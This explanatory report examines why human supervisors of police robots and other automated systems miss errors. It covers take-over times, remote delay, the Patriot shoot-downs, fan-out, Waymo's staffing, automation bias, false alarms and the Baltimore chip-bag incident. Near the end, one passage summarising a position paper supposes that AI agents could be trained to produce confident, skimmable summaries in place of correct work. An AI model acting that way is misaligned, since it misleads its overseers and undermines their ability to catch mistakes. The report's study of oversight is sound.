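The averages vary widely. People took an average of 0.87 seconds (standard deviation 0.24) in an experiment where they had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign, and 19.8 seconds (standard deviation 9.3) in one where the car gave a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues report that Eriksson and Stanton's earlier review of 25 studies found an average of 2.96 seconds. The example gives the officer 2.5 seconds for the same work, slightly less than the review's average.

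Take-over times vary partly because drivers take longer when they are given more time. Eriksson and Stanton found that experimenters most often gave drivers 3, 4, 6 or 7 seconds, and that the average take-over times for these budgets were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds. One could therefore object that the example is too pessimistic, because an officer who saw that he had 2 seconds would hurry.

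A supervisor might stop the robot in time. If he matched the 0.87 seconds from the stop-sign experiment, it would halt a little less than a meter short of the person. But those drivers knew what the sign meant and how to respond, while an officer watching a street scene has to recognize a mistaken turn among hundreds of correct ones. Earlier reviewers also looked at how well drivers took over, and concluded that drivers did better with more time. Reviewers in one paper considered less than 7 seconds too little for a fully distracted driver, and those in another thought 10 seconds seemed adequate.

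In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or a vibration. Handheld devices and tasks that occupied their eyes slowed them down. Age made no consistent difference. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a separate review of 51 studies, associates take-over alerts with almost 65% shorter take-over times.

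That is a strong argument for alarms, but an alarm sounds only if the machine detects that something is wrong. The robot that turned towards the child did not detect its mistake, so no alarm sounded. The supervisor has to notice errors of this kind without help, so the alerted driver is the wrong comparison.

### The slow tail

A department needs to know how long supervisors' slowest responses take, because the average is a poor guide to safety. If the average response takes exactly the time available, a large share of responses will be too late.

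Take-over times have a long tail of slow responses, because a person can be several seconds slower than average but not several seconds faster. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was typically about 12% higher than the median in the 14 studies that reported both, a gap that a few very slow responses would produce. They also found that the mean and standard deviation rise together, so conditions that slow people down also make their response times less predictable.

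A rough calculation assumes that the officer's part of the work takes 2.5 seconds on average and that his times follow a lognormal curve (a standard shape for skewed data) with the same 12% gap between mean and median. The network and brakes take 1.1 seconds, which leaves him 4.9 seconds if the robot is moving at 1 m/s. Although that is almost twice his average, he would still be too late about 5% of the time. At 3 m/s he would have 0.9 seconds and be too late about 97% of the time. The exact numbers depend on the assumed curve, but any curve with a long tail gives the same kind of answer.

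The experiments probably understate how slow the slowest responses can be. Martens and Zhang (2020), two members of the 2019 team, warn in their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* that averages hide individuals who took much longer. They describe collisions as outliers in the distribution and note that participants knew they were in an experiment. Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and many had only about 20 participants. An officer seven hours into a quiet shift, with no reason to expect trouble in the next few minutes, could easily be slower than any of the participants.

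The officer may only have to press a button, which is simpler than steering around an obstacle, as a driver may have to. But the driver has the advantage of sitting in the vehicle, facing the road, with only one road to watch.

### What distance adds

The driver's commands also reach the brakes at once, whereas a remote supervisor sees a delayed picture and his commands take time to reach the robot. At 3 m/s, a delay of 0.3 seconds each way means the robot is already 0.9 m beyond where the picture shows it, and it travels another 0.9 m between his sending a command and the robot receiving it.

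In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American self-driving companies about the delay between their vehicles and their remote staff. According to his office, average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for those abroad, and Nuro reported 200. Motional's delay was 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator and 80 from operator to vehicle. The example's 0.6-second round trip is therefore towards the slow end, though not far outside the delays companies operate with.

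Delays can also be much longer than these averages. May Mobility reported one of the fastest connections, at 100 to 140 milliseconds, but its worst case was 500 milliseconds. Tesla gave no delay figures, although it told the senator that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance, where a person only advises the car. A police supervisor who can halt a robot but does not steer it is somewhere between the two. Any delay reduces the time he has to stop the robot, so losing 0.6 seconds matters a lot if he has 2 seconds and hardly at all if he has 60.

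### A missile crew with a minute to decide

In 2003, a minute was not enough time for the crew of an American missile battery to stop an automated system. The case comes from war and involves equipment that no police department owns, but it is one of the best-documented of its kind.

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the system does not fire until an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley writes that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft.

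The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry into how a Patriot missile crew shot down a Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began to descend, a new symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query to check whether it was a friendly aircraft and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both Tornado crew members died instantly.

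The crew had followed their rules of engagement, but they were misled by problems that had nearly all arisen earlier and elsewhere. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world instead of just those Iraq was known to have, and it was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it. The Tornado's crew did not know that their identification system had a fault, probably a power failure. The aircraft could also have answered a second, unencrypted type of query, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had no data link to headquarters and spoke to it by radio through a neighboring battery. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigation attributed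 the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, which seems closer to the truth.

The crew could have waited. The board thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. But the crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the symbol had been right, waiting might have killed them. A minute, about twenty times the average take-over time for drivers, was more than enough for them to see the symbol, understand what it was supposed to mean and press the button. But they could not find out whether the symbol was wrong, because they had almost nothing to check it against.

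The time budget is a limited measure because extra seconds help only if the supervisor can use them to learn something. An officer with a minute to confirm a flagged face is not much better off than one with five seconds if the only evidence is the software's match and one blurred frame.

### The second shoot-down

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before anything fired. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not engage a target until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. In effect, this added an approval step to a system that otherwise allowed only a veto.

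On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. According to Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command center also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected the track and concluded that it was under attack. Each report made the other positions more confident. All three had mistaken a Navy jet for a missile, but their agreement looked like independent confirmation.

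The officer directing the engagement then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Hawley attributes the original track to electromagnetic interference between radars and says there was never a missile. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own seeker, but found and hit Lieutenant Nathan White's aircraft, killing him.

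The Washington Post gives a simpler account, in which the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, from NBC News, fits Hawley's account better. It quotes the investigation as saying that the center ordered the battery to launch status and that the missiles were then launched, in violation of the proper procedures for obtaining that status. If Hawley is right, the approval step failed because the person giving approval did not know they were giving it.

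The operators could still have stopped the attack in principle, because a Patriot missile can be aborted in flight. An Army board later concluded that there had been enough evidence to do so, a judgment Hawley calls hindsight bias. White's father told reporters that the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than 10 seconds after his son saw them launch. That is plenty of time for a driver to brake, but very little for a team to change its mind when it has just persuaded itself that it is under attack.

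Hawley (2007) notes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the two aircraft made up 18% of the 11 targets American Patriot units engaged in the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, explains how a system that did well against Iraqi missiles could still engage friendly aircraft. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq had only nine ballistic missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot's radars may therefore have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. The same applies to police robots, which will meet thousands of harmless people for each dangerous one.

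The Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which is sensible when there is time for it. But some of the Iraqi rockets had such short flights that crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage them, according to the Arms Control Association. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its permission for every shot. Hawley says this was often impractical against ballistic missiles and in essence took Patriot out of the fight. He sees the major problem with Patriot as the lack of "decision leverage points" in automatic mode, where operators had few places to influence what the system was doing short of switching it off. Extra time would have helped operators more if they had had more ways to intervene.

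### How many robots can one person supervise?

So far the supervisor has had one machine to watch, but police departments and drone makers want each person to handle several. Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can supervise, and a simple formula gives its upper limit.

Two quantities determine it. Neglect time is how long a robot can work before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor spends on it once it does. Suppose an officer has just dealt with one robot, which will now run by itself for the neglect time. While it does, he can attend to others, each of which takes one interaction time. He can fit in neglect time ÷ interaction time of them before the first robot needs him again. Counting the first one as well:

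fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can go 60 seconds without help and then needs 15, the fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. The officer serves the five robots in rotation, and the first one needs him again just as he finishes with the fifth.

Each robot needs the supervisor for 15 seconds out of every 75, or 20% of the time, so five robots take up all of his time. He can keep up only if they need him one at a time, and even then he has no time to take a break or watch a robot that has not signaled for help. In practice, their needs overlap. If those needs arise independently, the chance that none of the other four robots needs him while he is busy with one is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%, so the chance that at least one does is about 59%.

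The next table adds the average wait for help, calculated with a standard queueing model in which the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around 60 and 15 seconds. The figures are again illustrative.

| Robots per officer | Chance that another robot also needs help | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 3 seconds |
| 3 | 36% | 7 seconds |
| 4 | 49% | 12 seconds |
| 5 | 59% | 19 seconds |

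These waits are averages, so some will be much longer. With two robots, there is no wait four times out of five, but the average wait is still longer than all the time the supervisor has in the example of the robot at 3 m/s. A department that relied on the formula alone could assign five robots to one officer and believe that the number was justified.

Fan-out also depends on what the robots are doing. A drone on its way to a call may need almost no attention from its pilot. A drone he is using to follow a running suspect through a crowd may need his constant attention, so its neglect time is close to zero and the formula gives a fan-out of 1. A pilot could reasonably supervise four drones in transit, then be overloaded ten minutes later when he has to follow suspects with two of them.

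US federal rules used to require an operator to fly a police drone to the scene by hand, Techdirt reports, and the FAA still decides case by case whether one pilot may fly several. The agency could expect a department applying to do this to show how often its drones need a person, for how long, and on what kinds of calls. None of the programs described earlier appears to have published these figures, though they would be easy to extract from flight logs.

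### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Robotaxi companies operate with far more vehicles per person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent.

The ratio does not show that one person can supervise 43 robots. Waymo says that its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They give advice when a car requests help, and the car can reject it. In this report's terms, they are not on the loop for the driving and do not really supervise it. The ratio is also rough, because some of the 70 belong to a team that handles emergencies and collisions, and not every car is on the road at once.

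By the same formula, if each request took an agent 30 seconds, a car would have to go about 21 minutes between requests for the agents just to keep up at this ratio. We don't know whether Waymo's cars go that long. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their vehicles need help, and without that number we can tell very little about safety from a staffing ratio.

A police department that cites Waymo's ratio to support its own would be comparing two different jobs. Police expect their supervisors to watch what is happening on the street, which Waymo says its agents do not do.

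### When all the robots need help at once

The 59% figure assumed that the robots' needs arise independently, but one event can make many robots need a person at once. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, which produced a "concentrated spike" in requests. The backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

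The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that officials at a later hearing said at least three of the stopped cars had got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said it did not look like a software failure in the cars, and he thought the company should have suspended the service earlier.

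The cars also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such gridlock may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate problem. The fan-out formula also treats each robot as a separate problem.

A staffing level based on average demand can be enough on 364 days of the year and fail completely on the one day when a common cause affects the whole fleet. Many things could affect several police robots at once, including a storm, a network fault, a buggy software update, or gunfire in a square where three of them are patrolling. Police are also busiest on those days, so officers who might have helped with the robots would be out on the street.

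### When can an alert wait?

The usual reply is that most alerts are not urgent. A robot blocked by a delivery van can wait a minute. Techdirt notes that a large share of drone flights in Chula Vista were for low-risk calls, such as loud music, and anyone is unlikely to be harmed if the pilot looks at a noise complaint a little later. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* reports that Waymo told Markey its cars resolve most of their own requests before a person responds, though this is a secondhand account of the company's own description.

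The reply is largely right, and it explains how one person can supervise several robots. It holds for a particular alert if the time budget is longer than the wait for the supervisor's attention plus the time the supervisor needs to respond. With five robots per officer and the illustrative figures above, that total averages about 23 seconds (19 + 3.6). A department would want a time budget well above this average.

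That requires the robot to have somewhere safe to wait. A drone can hover as long as its battery lasts. A wheeled robot can stop where it is, unless it would block a fire exit or an ambulance. Several self-driving companies say their cars pull over if they lose contact with remote staff, which helps if there is a clear space at the roadside.

The robot must also recognize when it needs help and wait for it. A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who was trapped underneath it. Koopman writes that the car misdiagnosed the crash, alerted the remote center and began to pull over without waiting for an answer, dragging the pedestrian along. The remote staff had no time to intervene.

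A police officer can share his attention among robots that ask him whether to send a patrol to an open window, because he can still answer half a minute later, but not among robots that may hit somebody. With only 2 seconds to intervene, he would probably be too late even if he were watching a single robot, so its low speed and its own brakes have to protect the person in front of it.

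## Why do people miss the failures of machines they monitor?

A slow robot with good brakes gives the officer time to act, but he still has to notice that something is wrong. Psychologists have studied why people fail to notice since the Second World War, and they describe at least four causes. Attention falls during a long watch. People who only watch a task understand it less well than people who do it. Supervisors check a reliable machine too little, and over months or years they can lose the skill needed to judge it. A supervisor can have any of these problems without the others. For example, an alert officer may trust the software too much in his first ten minutes, and a veteran who is skeptical of it may be too drowsy to notice a failure. Almost all of the experiments come from laboratories, aviation and medicine, and nobody appears to have published one on police who supervise robots.

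### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more signals as a watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to find out, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour it jumped two steps at once, and participants had to press a key when they noticed. Most of the decline in their performance came within the first hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, and 27% and 28% in the last two.

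A double jump occurred about once in 150 steps. A good patrol robot should make serious mistakes far less often than that, and rarity itself makes mistakes easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a tool among other objects, in a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, because they had got used to answering "no" and stopped looking sooner.

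Some psychologists doubt how far the clock test applies outside the laboratory. Peter Hancock, in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013), argues that the decline in performance is largely a product of badly designed tasks that people would never choose to do. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argue that many modern experiments cannot show that people become worse at seeing the signal, because people may only become less ready to report it. A child in front of the robot is in the same danger whether the officer fails to see the threat or is slow to believe it.

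A control room is also less monotonous than a blank clock, though this may not help operators notice failures. Cummings and colleagues (2013) had people supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours with little to do, and found that they were distracted almost half the time. The officer whose robot hit the child was wide awake, but he was watching a fight, which was more interesting than a robot that had worked properly all evening.

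### Watching instead of doing

Even an attentive supervisor may understand less than he thinks, because people who monitor a task they no longer perform can lose awareness and skill. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. It differs from a robot being "off the loop", since a person who watches a robot continuously can still have the problem.

The standard experiment is Endsley and Kiris's *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey. Depending on the condition, they had no help, received advice from a computer, approved its choices, could veto them, or left everything to it. Then the computer failed and they had to decide by themselves.

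People who had relied on more automation took longer to decide after it failed. Endsley and Kiris also measured their situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Participants with automation perceived the basic facts about as well as those without it, but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to participants passively receiving the answer instead of actively working on the problem.

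A police supervisor could have the same difficulty. He might correctly report where the robot is and how many people are near it, but not notice that it has been passing closer to people all evening. If the department tested only whether he was looking at the screen, it would not detect this problem.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Psychologists use "complacency" to mean that a person checks a machine too little, and "automation bias" to mean that a person accepts its output instead of checking for himself. Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, in which he follows a wrong instruction from the machine. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) traces both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention.

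In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they were supposed to catch anything it missed. They caught 33% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when its reliability alternated between higher and lower. In a further experiment, the gauges were the only task, and participants monitored them well. Complacency therefore came from having other work to do, not simply from laziness. Participants took time away from the task that seemed to need them least, which was reasonable while the automation worked.

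Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both kinds of automation bias in students who monitored a simulated cockpit. When the computer aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice and instructions do not reliably prevent either. A recent medical trial also suggests that training does not remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, advice from a language model on six written cases. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice was correct.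 The study was a small preprint, and some of the difference may be due to correct advice raising scores rather than errors lowering them.

### Losing the skill to take over

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is a short essay about industrial plants and contains no experiment. Bainbridge observed that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, including taking over when something unusual happens. Taking over requires more skill than the routine work did, but the person now gets less practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She also pointed out that if an alarm is used to make up for poor attention, someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

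Later evidence suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what had failed. In medicine, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in Poland before and after clinics introduced AI that points out growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

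An officer who supervises robots could lose the ability to read a street, for example to tell a nervous man from one who is about to run, even though he will not forget how to press a stop button. Supervisors who have never patrolled won't have this ability in the first place.

### Better routine work, worse recovery

Automation can help people with normal work and still leave them less able to deal with its failures. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) tested this by pooling 18 experiments. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analyzing information to selecting an action.

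Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find this trade-off when they studied licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. They question whether results from simple laboratory tasks apply to trained crews doing complex work. Police supervisors probably have more training than a student in an experiment but much less than a reactor operator.

The trade-off, where it exists, does not show that a department should automate less. Suppose officers doing a job by hand make 100 mistakes and catch 80 in time, which leaves 20. If a robot doing the same job makes 10 mistakes and its supervisor catches 3, that leaves 7. The supervisor catches a much smaller share of the mistakes, but the public is safer because fewer go uncaught. The conclusion changes if the robot's remaining mistakes are more serious, or if the department bought the robot on the promise that a person would catch nearly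 all its mistakes.

### Why most alarms are false

An alarm seems the obvious way to help a supervisor whose attention drifts. But if errors are rare, even an accurate alarm is usually wrong when it sounds. Suppose that 1 of a robot's decisions in 1,000 is wrong, and that an alarm catches 99% of the wrong decisions but also sounds for 2% of the correct ones. Over 100,000 decisions, this happens:

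| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Correct decisions | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,097 | 97,903 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms, about 1 in 21, are real. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the alarm catches 99% of errors, and an officer could easily take this to mean that 99% of alarms are real.

If the robot makes ten decisions a minute, the officer hears an alarm about every five minutes and a real one about every 100 minutes. If the robot improves and the alarm stays the same, a smaller share of alarms are real. With only 1 wrong decision in 10,000, about 1 alarm in 200 is real. To make half the alarms real at the original error rate, the manufacturer would have to cut false alarms from 2% of correct decisions to about 0.1%.

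An officer who dismissed every alarm would be right 20 times out of 21, so he might get into the habit, though this is not inevitable. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined alerts that warn American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Nearly half were false, yet controllers who received more false alerts were no less responsive to them. The controllers could check an alert against their own radar picture, and their false alarms were much less common than 20 in 21.

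School weapon scanners have a worse ratio. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that Evolv scanners process 14,000 entries each morning at 27 high schools in Baltimore City. About 4,200 of these (30%) set off an alert, nearly all for things like laptops and drink containers. School officials said the scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun since. They suggested that the scanners deter students from bringing weapons, which is possible, but the numbers would be the same if there were few weapons to find, or if the scanners missed some, as the Federal Trade Commission alleges happened at other schools.

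A false alert from a scanner usually leads to a search of a student's bag. The consequences are much more serious if a false alert brings armed police, and even a robot that only observes could send such an alert.

### A bag of chips in Baltimore County

Baltimore County's schools use a system called Omnilert that searches video from ordinary security cameras for guns. A patrol robot with similar software could send police the same kind of alert. The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found* reports that the system covers 9,500 cameras under a three-year, $2.6 million contract. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that it had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required anyone to call the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* describes this as 99% false positives, which slightly overstates the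 finding because the system could correctly detect a gun that was no threat, such as a police officer's own.

On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends, waiting for a ride home from football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun.

Two groups of people then reviewed the alert and disagreed. Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed it first. According to the students' later legal complaint, as summarized in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026), the alert carried a 90% confidence rating, and the staff approved it and sent it on. Omnilert told CBS News (*Baltimore County students sue over AI system*) that the image closely resembled a gun and that its staff verified and forwarded it "within seconds".

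The district's reviewers were right to cancel the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) says that two district safety officials and a police employee assigned to school safety reviewed and canceled it between 7:05 and 7:06. The complaint says they recognized a bag of chips. Under the district's procedure, the cancellation should have ended the matter.

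But the alert had gone to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. The school's principal also had it, though she was supposed to receive it only for information. She opened it from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that enlarging the image on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation message. According to The Baltimore Banner, she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff and spoken to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

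At 7:17 the principal contacted the school's police officer. She wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. Since it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct. By the time the first patrol car arrived at 7:23, the principal's doubt had been lost and police were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon", in the district's words.

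At least six police cars came. Officers, many with their guns drawn, ordered the four students to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that police bent him over the hood of a car and found only the Doritos bag. According to the complaint, one officer remarked that "AI is not the best", and another thanked the students for not running away.

The four students, who are all Black, sued in November 2026, and no court has yet ruled on their claims. They allege that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, but she told investigators that she hadn't noticed it. Their lawyer says in Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* that every officer had a photo of the boy holding the chips. If so, the officers could have checked the report before they drew their guns, and either did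 not look at the photo or did not believe what they saw. CBS News places the cancellation after the search, which conflicts with both the district's timeline and the complaint.

The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, reasoning that it detects objects and does not use race. The software could still make more mistakes about some groups than others, and checking that would require error rates for each group. The finding also leaves open whether the principal would have called the police about white students, a question Allen's grandfather raised.

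The superintendent at the time said that the program "did what it was supposed to do". This is partly true, since the district's reviewers found the mistake within about two minutes. But they could only cancel the alert in the system, not withdraw it from recipients' phones. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved. Omnilert told TMZ that a canceled alert needs to stay canceled (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). The district still uses the system in all its schools.

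### Skipping the check

The designated reviewers in Baltimore County did their check, but police using face recognition have often skipped theirs. The software compares a photo with a database and returns people who look similar. Many departments tell officers to treat a match only as a lead and to find other evidence before making an arrest.

In January 2025, The Washington Post investigated whether police corroborate facial recognition matches before arresting people. It obtained detailed records from 23 police departments. In 15 of them, across 12 states, officers had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, according to Slashdot. Most of these arrests violated the departments' own policies, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The Post confirmed eight wrongful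 arrests, and Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) notes that seven of the eight people were Black.

In several cases, officers relied on their own judgment that the two faces matched, or showed the suspect's photo to a witness. Techdirt's *Cops Are Still Bypassing Facial Recognition Controls To Build Cases* describes the case of a man named Parks, where DNA and fingerprints pointed to someone else. The Post found no sign that police ever charged the other man.

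Showing the photo to a witness may not be an independent check on the software. The software picked the man because he resembles the culprit, and a witness who sees him among people who look less similar will tend to choose him for the same reason. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. The Patriot crews made a comparable mistake when several positions agreed about a missile that did not exist.

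These figures do not show how often officers skip the check. The Post could study only departments that kept detailed records, and many people arrested without corroboration may have been guilty. Officers may also skip checks because they are short of time. But phrases like "100% match" suggest that at least some of them believed the software.

The best-known account of hurried approvals is *'Lavender': The AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (+972 Magazine and Local Call, April 2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that marked people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. Officers said the main check was whether the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

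The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The officers are anonymous, and the public has no records to check the two accounts against.

If the officers are right, about five of 50 approvals would be mistakes, and checking that the target was male would catch only those in which the system had marked a woman. More time would not have helped much without a better check, and the same was true of the Patriot crew that had a minute to decide.

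### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) combines several of these findings into the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper about AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step computer tasks, such as writing and testing software. It reports no new experiment and does not discuss police robots.

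One argument starts from what an overseer needs, including attention, situation awareness, critical judgment and knowledge of the job. An agent produces more material than a person can review and keeps asking for approval, so users start to approve by habit. They also get less practice at the work because the agent does it. As agents improve, people step in less often but in harder cases, which they are by then least prepared to handle.

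Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions to them. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may reward agents for confident summaries instead of correct work, which makes the next mistake harder to spot. A similar loop is conceivable with police software if a vendor trained it to treat every match an officer confirmed as correct, including a false match the officer approved at 3 a.m. without checking carefully.

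Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine only returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize. This shows that overseeing an agent is harder, but not that people will fail to get better at it. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people would have to assess the explanations with the same weakened judgment, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. This reply is more convincing, and it fits the experiments in which people followed a computer's advice while the gauges in front of them contradicted it.

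The evidence for the overall claim is still thin. Much of it comes from people who use AI for their own writing or programming, and some is software developers' accounts of their growing boredom. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports, from a literature review and interviews with 14 experts, that operators review an agent's work less critically once it has proved useful. This is informed opinion and does not measure how many errors the operators miss. The slogan also combines fatigue with loss of skill, although sleep may cure fatigue but will not restore lost skill.

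A police department could test the claim on robots by randomly assigning officers to supervise them full time, supervise them part time, or stay on patrol. Every few months, all the officers would watch the same recorded robot patrols, with planted errors, and try to stop the robot at the right moments. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the full-time supervisors should fall behind the others over a year, missing more errors or responding more slowly. Testing them again after a week off would help separate fatigue from lost skill. The full-time supervisors might also improve, since spotting a robot's mistakes is a skill people can practice.

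### When supervisors do catch errors

People monitored the engine gauges well when they had nothing else to do, and they caught most failures when the automation's reliability visibly varied. They also checked an automated aid's advice more thoroughly if they had seen it make mistakes during training, though some of them still followed a wrong diagnosis (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008).

The evidence and time a supervisor has also matter. Air traffic controllers had a radar picture that could confirm or refute an alert. The district's reviewers in Baltimore County had an image and one fairly simple question to answer, and they could take another minute without anyone getting hurt. A supervisor watching a moving robot may have none of these advantages. A supervisor judging a match or an alert is also more likely to agree with the software if he sees its answer before forming his own, according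 to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite.

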